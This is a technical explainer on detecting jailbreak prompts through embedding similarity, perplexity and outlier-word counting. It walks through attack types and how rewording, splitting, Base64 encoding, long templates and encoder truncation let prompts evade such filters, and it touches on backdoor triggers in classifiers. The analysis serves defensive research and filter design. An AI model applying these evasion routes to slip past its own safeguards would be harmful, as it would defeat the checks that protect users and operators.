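# Semantic similarity as a signal for detecting jailbreak prompts

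## Jailbreak prompts, embeddings and detection scores

A jailbreak prompt is text written to make a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. Most jailbreak prompts combine this request, called the core question, with other text that changes how the model responds. In semantic similarity detection, one family of defences, a small program turns each incoming prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compares that list with others, and blocks the prompt if the result crosses a set limit.

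*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of jailbreak defences, describes a jailbreak as having two steps. An attacker crafts a prompt, and a judge then checks whether the model's response meets the attacker's harmful goal. Success therefore depends on the response, but a prompt-only filter classifies the prompt before the model has responded.

### Three kinds of jailbreak prompt

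Researchers usually sort jailbreaks by how attackers produce them. Wang and colleagues distinguish prompts written by people, prompts optimised by a search algorithm, prompts generated by another language model, prompts that disguise the request, and attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation. For detection, it is more useful to sort prompts by features of their text, because a detector has only the text to work with and one production method can yield very different texts. For example, *TERM* (2026), a paper on a newer defence, notes that optimisation yields strings of apparent gibberish in the GCG attack and readable prose in the AutoDAN attack.

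**Garbled strings.** The core question stays in plain words, and the attacker attaches a sequence of characters that no person would normally write.

**Fluent templates.** A template surrounds a core question with other text, such as a role-play scene, a persona or a hypothetical case. Every sentence is grammatical, and the core question often appears word for word in the template.

**Rewordings.** The attacker changes the core question, for instance by paraphrasing it, splitting it into harmless-looking parts, encoding it, or translating it into a language in which the model's safety training is weaker. The original wording may disappear entirely.

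Real prompts mix these kinds. *TERM* lists the attack ReNeLLM, which rewrites the request and places it inside nested scenarios. Some harmful prompts have no disguise. *DoubtProbe* (2026), another defence paper, treats these direct requests as an important test because a defence that depends on recognising templates could miss them.

The signals a filter can use depend on the kind of jailbreak prompt. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, let through 62% of the GCG prompts and every prompt from the other eight attacks. Such a filter can't detect jailbreak prompts written in fluent prose, so a detector needs another signal for them, and meaning is the obvious candidate.

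### From text to embedding

A sentence encoder is a model that turns a text into an embedding, which is a fixed-length list of numbers, or vector. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. As *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (Baidya, 2026) explains, the encoder first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a neural network then computes a vector for each token. Each token's vector depends on the surrounding tokens, so "bank" gets a different vector beside "river" than beside "loan".

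A prompt of 200 tokens now has 200 vectors, and the encoder has to reduce them to one. The usual way is to average them. If the token vectors are h₁ to hₙ, the average is

e = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

The encoder, or the software around it, then divides e by its own length, so that every embedding has length one and embeddings differ only in direction. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (Hara, Kurita and colleagues, 2026) describes both steps as standard practice. The resulting lists of numbers are short compared with what goes into them. EmbeddingGemma, a Google encoder with 308 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), produces 768 numbers for any text (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2025, *EmbeddingGemma*).

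Two texts can have nearly the same average token vector even when their token vectors are scattered quite differently. Hara and colleagues measured this loss of information on 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts, using a score that runs from 0 (no loss) to 1. BERT, an older general-purpose language model, scored 0.396, while GTE-base, an encoder made by training BERT to compare texts, scored 0.018. However, one small encoder, all-MiniLM-L12-v2, did worse than the model it was built from. Some designers avoid averaging. *Focus On Facts* (2026) uses the last token's vector because an average may dilute a small factual change, and BAAI's *bge-base-en-v1.5*, the documentation for a popular family of encoders, specifies the first token's vector.

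This last detail is easy to get wrong. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) presents a prompt filter that runs on the smallest English encoder in the same BAAI family and gives the averaging formula for it, but the formula may not describe what the software computed.

Embeddings come to reflect meaning through training. In *Sentence-BERT*, an early and influential work on comparing sentences by their embeddings, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) found that averaging BERT's token vectors gave poor results. Across seven sets of sentence pairs, the similarity scores had an average rank correlation of 0.55 with human ratings, compared with 0.61 for a much older method that averages fixed word vectors. After they trained BERT on sentence pairs with labels such as "contradiction", the correlation rose to 0.75. What counts as similar therefore depends on the training examples. Baidya points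 out that an encoder trained to put paraphrases together may still place a question far from its correct answer. By the same reasoning, an encoder that wasn't trained on jailbreaks may put two attack prompts close together because they share a topic or a format, not because both are attacks.

Encoders also have a length limit. BAAI lists 512 tokens for its English models, and Baidya notes that encoders cut off any text beyond their limit. To screen a long prompt in full, an operator has to split it or choose an encoder with a larger limit.

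### Cosine similarity

To compare two embeddings, most systems use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. For vectors u and v the formula is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖u‖ is the length of u. Take u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3). The product sum is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each vector has length √(9 + 16) = 5. The cosine similarity is 24 / 25 = 0.96, which means that the two point in almost the same direction. Scaling the vectors to length one beforehand gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and the product sum alone is then 0.96. This is why systems scale embeddings in advance: each comparison afterwards takes only multiplication and addition.

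A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are unrelated, but real encoders often use only a narrow part of that range. BAAI says that the first version of its encoders gave scores between about 0.6 and 1, so a score above 0.5 did not indicate similarity, and that version 1.5 eases the problem. In *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, GiliGold, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reported a score of 0.75 for a sentence about company profits and one about painting on canvas, and 0.84 for the words "glass" and "smelly". Even when every score is high, the scores can still be in the right order, which is enough for a search engine. A filter that must block or allow prompts also needs a cut-off value, and a value that suits one encoder may be useless for another. BAAI recommends choosing the cut-off from the distribution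 of scores on one's own data.

### From a score to a decision

A detector has to turn a prompt's embedding into a single score. The score may be the prompt's cosine similarity to the nearest entry in a known-attack bank, which stores the embeddings of earlier attack prompts, or its distance from a collection of ordinary prompts. It may also be a probability from a classifier, a small model that learned from labelled examples which regions of the embedding space contain attacks. The operator sets a threshold, and the filter blocks any prompt whose score reaches it. Reflex-Guard, for example, blocks a prompt by default if its estimated probability of harm is at least 0.25.

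Suppose that an operator tries three thresholds on 100 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts, with these invented results:

| Threshold | Attacks flagged (of 100) | Harmless prompts flagged (of 1,000) | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 98 | 200 | 98% | 20% |
| 0.80 | 90 | 50 | 90% | 5% |
| 0.90 | 60 | 5 | 60% | 0.5% |

Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both, so neither is very informative without the other.

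The false positive rate is especially important because attacks are rare in ordinary use. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, 100,000 prompts contain 100 attacks. At the middle threshold, the detector flags 90 of them and about 5,000 harmless prompts, which is about 55 false alarms for each attack it catches. In *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, Galinkin and Sablotny (2025) tested three public detectors on their data, found false positive rates from 20% to 72%, and called all three rates unacceptably high.

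AUC summarises a detector's performance over all possible thresholds. It is the chance that the detector gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless prompt, so a detector that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5. The example contains 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 pairs of an attack and a harmless prompt, and if the attack has the higher score in 97,000 of them, the AUC is 0.97. Even at that AUC, an operator who can tolerate only 0.5% false positives would use the highest threshold in the table and miss 40 of the 100 attacks.

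None of these figures measures whether an attack obtained the content it sought. Researchers measure that with the attack success rate, the share of attack prompts judged to have obtained the refused content. Wang and colleagues report it separately from the share of attacks that pass the filter, and the two can differ widely. Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, let through all 315 of their harmful requests in Bengali, but only 4.4% succeeded against Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model behind the filter. The success rate was also 4.4% without any filter, so the low rate was due to the model's own resistance. The success rate also depends on how responses are judged. Wang and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o, grade each response from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as success, so their success rates exclude partial answers.

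### Where the filter sits

Similarity filters usually run before the model and check only the prompt. If the filter flags a prompt, the user receives a stock refusal and the model never runs. Some other defences inspect the model's internal activity while it runs, which requires access that operators of a commercial model often lack. Others check the finished answer, so they have to wait for it. When Wang and colleagues tested the same detector before and after the model, it always added more delay when placed after.

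Embeddings also reduce computation, because an encoder processes each text once and all later comparisons are simple arithmetic. Reimers and Gurevych gave the example of finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences. Feeding every pair through BERT would take about 50 million runs and 65 hours, whereas computing 10,000 embeddings took about 5 seconds and comparing them took about a hundredth of a second. With a known-attack bank, the operator embeds the old attacks in advance and runs the encoder once for each new prompt.

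Ahmed and colleagues report 37.6 milliseconds per prompt for Reflex-Guard, against 255 for Llama Guard 2, a language model that Meta trained to classify unsafe content. These figures are only roughly comparable. The Reflex-Guard figure is the sum of the separate component times in its fastest configuration, which averaged about 55 milliseconds for the full process, and the Llama Guard 2 figure comes from earlier work on other hardware. Wang and colleagues, using much faster processors, found that even the original Llama Guard added negligible delay. A small encoder still needs less computing power, and it can run on the operator's own machines, so users' prompts don't have to go to an outside service.

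The filter receives the core question and any template as one continuous text, with nothing to mark where one ends and the other begins. A researcher who assembled the attack can measure how far the added text has moved the meaning by computing prompt-question similarity, the cosine similarity between the full prompt and its core question. The filter has no separate copy of the question, so it must compare the prompt with something else, such as earlier attacks or ordinary traffic. Galinkin and Sablotny start from the observation that jailbreak prompts and other prompts use much the same words but have different embeddings. How useful that difference is for detection depends on which attacks and which harmless prompts are compared.

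## Why added text moves a prompt away from its question

A template is usually about something other than the core question, and it is often much longer. The whole prompt therefore differs in meaning from the question, and a defence could block prompts that differ too much. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), writing from the attacker's side in *Semantic Mirror Jailbreak*, argue that a template followed by a question differs so much from the question alone that simple similarity thresholds can stop it.

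The argument requires that added text move a prompt's embedding a long way, that harmless prompts move less, and that a filter can measure the movement. Added text moves the embedding because encoders average text, but the rest of the argument is weaker.

### A toy model of a wrapped question

Someone might put 535 tokens of role-play about a ship's captain before a harmless question of about 20 tokens: "How much of an old apple tree can I prune in one winter without losing next year's fruit?"

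Let q be the embedding of the question and t the embedding of the template, both of length one. Many encoders average their token vectors, as does the example code in Sentence Transformers' *all-mpnet-base-v2*, the documentation of a popular encoder. In an average, each part counts in proportion to its number of tokens, so a simple model of the prompt's embedding is

p = 535t + 20q

A true average would divide this by 555, but cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector. Now assume that the template and the question are unrelated, so that t and q are at right angles and t · q = 0. The product p · q is then 20, and by Pythagoras's theorem the length of p is √(535² + 20²). Prompt-question similarity is therefore

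cos(p, q) = 20 / √(535² + 20²) ≈ 0.04

If the template has only 20 tokens, the similarity is 20 / √(20² + 20²) ≈ 0.71.

The similarity between a prompt and its question depends only on how long the template is relative to the question. If the template is r times as long, the similarity is 1 / √(1 + r²). This gives 0.45 at twice the length, 0.20 at five times and 0.10 at ten times, so most of the drop comes early. By 535 tokens, the prompt's embedding points in almost the same direction as the template's, with cos(p, t) above 0.999.

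### Where real encoders depart from the toy

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, prove a more general result for a text of k sentences with equal weight. Let D be the average cosine distance between two of the sentences, where cosine distance is one minus cosine similarity. The average similarity between the sentences and the whole text is then

√(1 − D(k − 1)/k)

With two unrelated sentences, k is 2 and D is 1, and the formula gives 0.71, the same as the toy model's short template.

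The proof assumes that the encoder processes each sentence separately and averages the resulting vectors, but real encoders process the whole text together. Gao and colleagues therefore tested bge-large, a real encoder, on 600 groups of ten sentences from scientific papers. They joined each group into one text and encoded it. The more the ten sentences differed from one another, the further the text's embedding was from the embeddings of the individual sentences, with a rank correlation of 0.88. This supports the direction of the effect, but a rank correlation can't confirm the exact values.

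The prompt drifts from the question because the added text differs from it in meaning, and length only allows more drift. If the 535 added tokens were all about pruning apple trees, the prompt would stay close to the question. The toy model also treats the template as a single block with one direction. If the template were instead 27 passages of about 20 tokens, each unrelated to the others and to the question, the passages would partly cancel out, and the question's similarity to the prompt would be about 1/√28, or 0.19. A long scene on one theme therefore lowers the similarity more than the same amount of miscellaneous text.

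*Reading a Legal Question Word by Word* (Tran, 2026) tests more directly whether embeddings are additive, using 2,144 headlines from a Vietnamese legal website, about half of which contain more than one question. In four encoders, a weighted sum of two questions' separate embeddings came within 12 to 17 degrees of the embedding of the two-question headline (a cosine of about 0.96 to 0.98), so a sum is a fair approximation. Token counts are poor weights, however, because some words move the embedding much farther than others. In one of the encoders, a word containing a digit moved it about twice as far as an ordinary content word and four times as far as a question word such as "how". When another question came first, the direction in which a word moved the embedding also turned by about 60 degrees. The headlines average only 32 words and their questions usually concern the same matter, so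 a template of several hundred words on another subject would be a much harder test.

The assumption that template and question are unrelated also needs loosening. If their similarity is c, the formula becomes

cos(p, q) = (20 + 535c) / √(535² + 20² + 2 × 535 × 20 × c)

As the template grows, the score now falls towards c and stops there. Even ordinary pairs of texts can have a high c. Gao and colleagues measured the average distance between sentences from the same collection, and their results correspond to similarities of about 0.2 for all-mpnet, 0.4 for bge-large and 0.8 for e5-large. With these values for c, the long prompt scores 0.24, 0.43 and 0.81. These scores are only illustrative, because sentences from one collection aren't entirely unrelated, but they show that the same prompt can seem very far from its question with one encoder and very close with another. According to the documentation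 for a related encoder, Hugging Face's *multilingual e5 base*, scores normally range from 0.7 to 1.0 because of a training setting.

The position of text in a prompt also affects the embedding. Averaging ignores position, as *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (2024) points out, but encoders also learn signals for each token's position, and their training texts may favour some positions. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) compared embeddings of whole texts with embeddings of their parts. For text-embedding-3-large, a commercial encoder from OpenAI, the similarity on one dataset was 0.87 for the beginning, 0.75 for the middle and 0.73 for the end. Part of this gap may arise because writers often state their subject at the start. A question at the end of a prompt still probably affects the embedding less than its share of the tokens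 would suggest.

### Harmless prompts drift as well

The derivation doesn't depend on whether the question is harmful. Similarity drops to 0.04 when the apple tree question is placed inside the captain's story, and it would drop just as far for a harmful question of the same length.

Ordinary users often write such prompts. A tenant pastes in a lease and asks one question about the deposit. A teacher sets up a long historical role-play for a class and then asks about the price of bread. Some products also create them automatically through retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up documents and inserts them beside the user's question before the model runs. The lease is related to the tenant's question, which keeps the similarity above 0.04, but an attacker can also write a template related to their request. Ahmed and colleagues met the same difficulty with Reflex-Guard, their embedding-based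 filter. It looks for phrases that present a request as research or education, but doesn't block a prompt for these phrases alone because legitimate prompts use them too.

Drift is therefore evidence of wrapping, but whether wrapping is suspicious depends on the service. A long preamble may be rare enough to deserve attention on a site where people type one-line factual questions, but it means very little in a coding assistant, where users paste entire files.

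### What a filter can compare a prompt with

A filter also has no separate copy of the question, which Li and colleagues took from a dataset. It would first have to recover the question from the prompt, as some experimental defences try to do. If it succeeds, the operator can check the question directly for harmful content, and the similarity score adds only the fact that the user surrounded the question with other text.

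Without the question, a filter has to use some other reference, and the choice determines whether a high or a low similarity is suspicious.

| Reference | Similarity that raises the alarm | Attacks it misses | Harmless prompts it may flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The core question, recovered from the prompt | Low | Direct requests and close rewordings; prompts from which the filter recovers the wrong question | Role-play and long pasted documents |
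| A bank of harmful questions | High | Requests inside long templates; harmful subjects absent from the bank | Questions about the history or prevention of a harmful act |
| A known-attack bank | High | New templates; rewordings unlike earlier attacks | Harmless questions inside a familiar template |
| A model of ordinary prompts | Low | Attacks that resemble everyday requests | Rare subjects, unusual formats, less common languages |

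The toy model shows why the two banks miss different prompts. Suppose a bank of harmful questions contains the exact question an attacker asks. When the question sits inside 535 tokens of unrelated template, the prompt's similarity to that entry is only 0.04, and the filter lets it through. A known-attack bank works well against the same prompt if the bank already contains the template, because two prompts with the same 535-token template and unrelated 20-token questions have a similarity of 535² / (535² + 20²), or about 0.999. If the attacker keeps the question but switches to an unrelated template, the similarity is 20² / (535² + 20²), or about 0.001. Similarity to a known attack therefore depends almost entirely on the template, so a known-attack bank would also block the apple tree question if someone asked it inside a stored template.

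*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (2025) demonstrates a minimal bank of known attacks. Its code encodes a short list of earlier prompts with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small public encoder, and computes each new prompt's cosine similarity to them. The list includes both typical lines from jailbreak templates and a direct harmful request, so an operator can't tell from a high score alone whether a new prompt resembles a known jailbreak template or concerns a forbidden subject.

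A filter can also pair a bank of harmful prompts with a bank of harmless ones. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) examines one such filter, kNNGuard, which stores 50 allowed and 50 rejected examples for each task. For a new prompt, kNNGuard finds the 13 nearest examples and calculates the share that are rejected, giving closer examples more weight. It does this once with sentence embeddings and once with the language model's internal activity, then combines the two scores. Because the result depends on which examples are nearest, an encoder that gives high similarities to everything harms this method less than it harms a fixed cut-off.

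### The squeeze between two filters

An operator can run filters with different references together. For example, a content filter could block prompts close to a bank of harmful questions, while a template filter blocks prompts close to a bank of known templates. The harmful question is easy to recognise when an attacker adds little text, and the template is easy to recognise when they add a lot.

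In the toy model this constraint is exact. Let a be the prompt's similarity to its question and b its similarity to its template. Since the two parts are at right angles and make up the whole prompt, a² + b² = 1, so a and b can't both be small. If the content filter blocks at 0.6 and the template filter at 0.8, together they block every attack of this form, however long its template is, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. If both thresholds are 0.8, the squares add up to 1.28, and some prompts get past both filters.

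Several premises have to hold for this to work outside the toy:

- The banks have to contain the harmful question and the template, or something close to each. Distance from every harmful question is no sign of an attack, since nearly all ordinary prompts are distant from them too.
- The prompt has to consist of those two parts and nothing else.
- The complete request has to appear in one prompt, in a form whose meaning the encoder captures.
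- The thresholds have to be low enough to close the gap without blocking too many harmless prompts.

Rewording can break the second premise. The embedding of a reworded question may point partly in a direction that neither bank covers, in which case a² + b² is less than 1 and both scores can be low. A reworded question can also stay close to the harmful question and still obtain an answer, as Li and colleagues found, and then only the content filter can detect it. Splitting a request into parts undermines the third premise, because each part may look harmless, and so may their average. Encoding the request as a string of code undermines it more directly, because an encoder trained on ordinary sentences has little basis for connecting the string with its meaning.

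Ahmed and colleagues tested Reflex-Guard, which serves as the content filter here, on split and encoded requests. The test included 100 harmful requests in Base64, a common way to write data as letters and digits. The filter caught 7% of these when it processed the encoded text directly and 100% when it decoded the text first. Decoding therefore works well for encodings that a developer has anticipated. *Recursive language models for jailbreak detection* (2026) describes another detector that decodes its input before analysis, but it too supports only Base64.

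The 60 split requests had harmless-looking text around them, and Reflex-Guard caught none of them at its default threshold of 0.25. Ahmed and colleagues report that at a threshold of 0.03 it caught all 60 and flagged none of 2,000 harmless prompts. But the reported scores are inconsistent. The paper puts most of the 60 between 0.019 and 0.023, which is below even the lower threshold, but gives their mean as 0.05. The researchers also chose the threshold by trying several values on the same 60 attacks, and the harmless prompts came from a general collection of everyday instructions. It is still unclear how the lower threshold would treat a real researcher's long, careful question.

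### Prompts that exceed the encoder's limit

All of this assumes that the prompt fits within the encoder's input limit, and many encoders have limits below 555 tokens. In the table below, the question comes after the 535-token template.

| Encoder | Input limit (tokens) | Share of the template within the limit | Question within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 256 | 48% | No |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 384 | 72% | No |
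| multilingual-e5-base | 512 | 96% | No |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 32,768 | 100% | Yes |

The software settings can be misleading about input length. In *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512*, Hugging Face user luciancap001 found that the tokenizer had a higher limit than the one in the encoder's documentation. When paulmoonraker asked about a similar mismatch for all-mpnet-base-v2 in *max model size / max seq length*, a maintainer replied that the documented limit of 384 tokens takes priority. Even that limit may be too high, because Sentence Transformers state that they trained the encoder on sequences of at most 128 tokens and intended it for sentences and short paragraphs.

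When an encoder truncates a prompt, the similarity score reflects only the text within the token limit, so the same words can score differently depending on their order. If the question comes last and falls beyond the limit, the embedding represents only the opening of the template, and the toy model's similarity is exactly 0. If the question comes first and the limit is 256 tokens, the encoder processes the question and 236 tokens of template, which gives a similarity of 0.08.

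The same problem can make published measurements hard to interpret. Li and colleagues used all-mpnet-base-v2, described existing attacks as templates followed by questions, and measured average similarities of about 0.05 to 0.06 for one such attack. Unless they changed the encoder's default limit, it would have dropped the question from any prompt whose template ran past 384 tokens, so these low values may not show strong dilution.

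Ronchetti found that when a document comes before the question, a 256-token limit removes the question from 61% to 66% of prompts between 257 and 1,000 tokens and from all longer ones. Sentence embeddings performed at about chance level at detecting answers that the document doesn't support. Truncation wasn't the main reason, since they did no better on prompts that fitted within the limit. For detecting harmful content, the first 256 tokens were often enough. On prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, embeddings of the opening alone had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.81, depending on the language model in the experiment. Harmful material ran throughout those prompts, and their first, middle and last pieces were about equally informative. This would not hold for an attack that puts 20 harmful tokens after a long innocent scene.

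The usual remedy is to divide the prompt into chunks that fit the limit, score each one, and keep the highest score or the average of the highest few. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) lists the settings of 14 detectors for prompt injection, a related attack in which outside material such as a web page carries instructions to the model. Ten have a limit of 512 tokens, one has 1,024, and three have 2,048. Only four come with instructions to split long inputs. For the other ten, the evaluation cut the text at the limit.

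Chunks as large as the encoder allows solve truncation but leave most of the dilution in place. In the toy model, a 20-token question in a 256-token chunk still has a similarity of only 0.08, which rises to 0.71 when the chunk shrinks to 40 tokens. But small chunks can separate a sentence from the context that makes it harmless, or cut a request in half, so some systems make neighbouring chunks overlap. Splitting a document into more chunks also makes a false alarm more likely. If each harmless chunk has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold, and the chunks are independent, a document of ten harmless chunks has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, chance of raising a false alarm.

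In Ronchetti's test on long harmful prompts, scoring each prompt in chunks barely improved detection with embeddings. The encoder with the 32,768-token limit had an AUC of 0.847 with a single embedding per prompt, and 0.853 when the two highest scores from overlapping windows of about 256 tokens were averaged. The smaller encoder, which processed only the first 256 tokens, had an AUC of 0.894 with the same bank of long examples. Windows helped much more when the filter used the language model's internal activity, raising the AUC from 0.722 to 0.828.

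## Experiments with similarity and outlier thresholds

Li and colleagues published the main experiment on prompt-question similarity in February 2024. They also scored the same prompts by counting out-of-place words and by running a ready-made classifier. The count of out-of-place words is based on perplexity, a measure that researchers had already tried on its own as a jailbreak filter.

### The perplexity filter

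A language model gives each token in a text a probability, based on the tokens before it. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number. For a text x of t tokens, it is

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

The term −log p is a token's surprise, which is close to zero when the model gives the token a probability near 1 and grows larger as that probability falls. Perplexity averages the surprise over the text and then undoes the logarithm. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50.

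Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 to compute the perplexity of 1,407 prompts with garbled endings from the GCG attack. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000. They also scored 79 jailbreak prompts written by people and about 175,000 ordinary prompts. Most ordinary prompts in correct English scored low, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. These were often single words or short phrases, especially ones with code, mathematics, misspellings or words from other languages.

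A simple cut-off would therefore block many harmless prompts. But the garbled prompts are long, because each contains a full question and a long string, while many of the ordinary prompts with huge scores are very short. Alon and Kamfonas trained a small classifier on perplexity and length. On their test set, it caught 355 of the 359 garbled prompts that they counted as real attacks. It caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreak prompts, whose perplexity was much like that of ordinary text, and the researchers said their approach doesn't work on such prompts.

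Averaging perplexity over a whole prompt can also hide a short garbled section, much like the dilution of embeddings. If 100 fluent tokens with a perplexity of 20 come before 20 garbled tokens with a perplexity of 5,000, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 50. A windowed filter avoids this by scoring short stretches of the prompt separately and keeping the highest score. Alon and Kamfonas describe an early version by Jain and colleagues that blocked 80% of attacks optimised to keep perplexity low, but also rejected about 7% of the harmless instructions in a standard set.

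### Counting outlier words

*ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a related test that examines one word at a time. It was designed for text classifiers with a backdoor, a hidden weakness that an attacker plants during training. A backdoored classifier of film reviews works normally unless a review contains a trigger, such as the meaningless word "cf", in which case it gives whatever answer the attacker chose. Such triggers usually make a sentence less fluent, so removing one should make the sentence more predictable.

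ONION first computes the perplexity p₀ of the whole sentence with GPT-2. It then removes each word in turn and computes the perplexity pᵢ of what remains. The suspicion score of word i is the fall in perplexity:

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

If the score exceeds a set limit, the word is an outlier. ONION deletes all outliers and passes the cleaned sentence to the classifier.

Suppose the harmless sentence "My aunt pruned the old quince tree in March" has a perplexity of 140. This value and those below are invented.

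| Word removed | Perplexity without it | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|
| quince | 75 | 65 |
| old | 134 | 6 |
| tree | 190 | −50 |
| pruned | 230 | −90 |

"Quince" is a rare word, and the sentence reads just as well without it. Removing "pruned" leaves the sentence without a verb, which raises the perplexity. If removing each of the other words also raises the perplexity, the sentence has one outlier at a limit of 10 and two at a limit of 0.

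Real scores can be just as misleading. In one of Qi and colleagues' clean examples, "The movie exists for its soccer action and its fine acting", the word "soccer" scored 86.90. The planted trigger "mb" scored 86.88 in another review, so any threshold that flagged "mb" would also flag "soccer".

Such errors did little damage in ONION's original setting. For example, a favourable film review is still favourable without the word "soccer". Across the experiments, ONION lowered the attack success rate by an average of 56 percentage points and accuracy on clean text by about one point. In one test on film reviews, it deleted an average of 0.63 ordinary words per clean sentence, and 71% of the sentences lost none.

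Li and colleagues adapted ONION to detect jailbreaks by adding a second limit, on the number of outliers, and treating any prompt above it as an attack. Their version doesn't delete the outliers, and each ordinary word wrongly counted as one brings a harmless prompt closer to being blocked.

ONION was also weaker against fluent additions from the start. In Qi and colleagues' film-review test with BERT, it cut the attack success rate by 60 points when the trigger was a rare word, but by only 24 when it was an inserted sentence. *RAP* (2021), a paper on another backdoor defence, explains that ONION fails to remove a natural sentence because the sentence hardly changes the perplexity. Results still vary widely with the attack, the dataset and the model. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), attack success rates after ONION ranged from under 2% to 100%.

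These results are for backdoors, where the attacker has already altered the model, but they are also relevant to jailbreak templates, because a role-play scene consists of natural sentences in which no single word has to look out of place. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* presents a newer method that also searches for individual improbable tokens and again targets strings that optimisation produces.

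### Readings on 100 harmful questions

Li and colleagues used 100 harmful questions and three 7-billion-parameter chat models (Llama 2, Vicuna and Guanaco). They compared the plain questions with prompts from AutoDAN, an attack that produces readable templates. For each group they reported the average prompt-question similarity, the average number of outlier words at a suspicion limit of 0, and the share of prompts flagged by a public Laiyer.ai classifier trained to tell prompt injections from normal input.

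| Prompts | Similarity to the question | Outlier words | Flagged by the injection classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful questions | 100% | 1.63 | 0% |
| Template prompts for Llama 2 | 4.7% | 22.2 | 100% |
| Template prompts for Vicuna | 5.7% | 19.7 | 99% |
| Template prompts for Guanaco | 6.5% | 14.4 | 99.6% |

A similarity of 4.7% here is a cosine of 0.047. The template prompts are far from the plain questions on all three measures, but prompts that stayed close in meaning to the question passed all three.

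Every question in the first row of the table is harmful, yet the injection classifier flagged none, and the outlier count was low. These measures respond to the text around a request, so a direct request for forbidden content passes all of them.

Li and colleagues also used the outlier count as a filter. The success rate of the template prompts fell from 30.6% to 2.0% on Llama 2, from 79.8% to 13.4% on Vicuna and from 94.2% to 15.0% on Guanaco. The filter therefore stopped between 83% and 93% of the template prompts that would otherwise have succeeded. The success rate of the close prompts didn't change.

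### How the study chose its outlier limit

That last result was certain in advance because, for each model, Li and colleagues set the limit at the highest outlier count among their own close prompts and blocked only prompts above it.

An operator would set the limit using ordinary traffic and accept some rate of false alarms. The study had no harmless prompts, so it gives no false positive rate for any of the three measures. Real prompts include long documents and code, so a limit suited to real traffic might be much higher, and more of the template prompts might then pass as well.

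Still, a fairer limit would probably not have fixed the filter. On average, the close prompts had less than one outlier word more than the plain questions, so a limit strict enough to stop most of these prompts would also stop many harmless questions of similar length and style.

The gap between plain questions and templates is harder to interpret because Li and colleagues did not divide outlier counts by prompt length. If a question has 15 words and a template prompt has 400, the averages of 1.63 and 22.2 correspond to 10.9 and 5.6 outliers per 100 words, so the template would have the lower rate.

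The choice of 0 as the suspicion limit makes this worse. Treat each word as one token, and assume that removing a word leaves the surprise of the other words unchanged. If a text of n words has an average surprise of L, removing a word with surprise s lowers the average by

(s − L) / (n − 1)

The perplexity falls whenever s is greater than L, however slightly, so at a limit of 0 every word of above-average surprise would be an outlier. Real sentences have fewer outliers, because removing a word often makes its neighbours harder to predict, as with "pruned" in the earlier example. But a long text still has many more words that can exceed the limit, whether or not it is an attack.

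A fixed limit above 0 has the opposite bias. In a text with a perplexity of 50, removing a word whose surprise is 3 above the average lowers the perplexity by 7.3 if the text has 20 words, but by only 0.37 if it has 400. With a limit of 5, the word counts as an outlier only in the short text.

So the outlier counts in the study may largely reflect prompt length. A word count might have separated templates from plain questions just as well. It would also have flagged a prompt from a tenant who pasted in a lease, and the outlier count might do the same.

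### What the similarity scores were compared with

Li and colleagues reported success rates for prompts at or above several levels of similarity, but they didn't test similarity as a filter. Every successful template prompt had a similarity below 0.70, so a filter that blocked prompts below that threshold would have stopped them all. However, the filter would need the core question to measure similarity, and a filter in use doesn't have it.

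The phrase "original question" can also mislead. A prompt close to its original question can still be harmful, because the original here was a harmful request. It resembled a benign question only in form, as it was short, grammatical and free of any template. When two filters are combined, the content filter has to catch prompts that stay close to the original, and the study tested only the template filter.

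As a countermeasure, Li and colleagues suggest that a service could detect when an attacker keeps sending very similar prompts and refuse to answer. They didn't test this. It would need care to avoid refusing ordinary users, who also rephrase a question when the first answer disappoints them.

### What counted as a successful attack

The success rates are based on a list of refusal phrases. An attack counted as a failure if the response contained any phrase on the list, such as "I apologize". Any other response counted as a successful attack, whatever it said.

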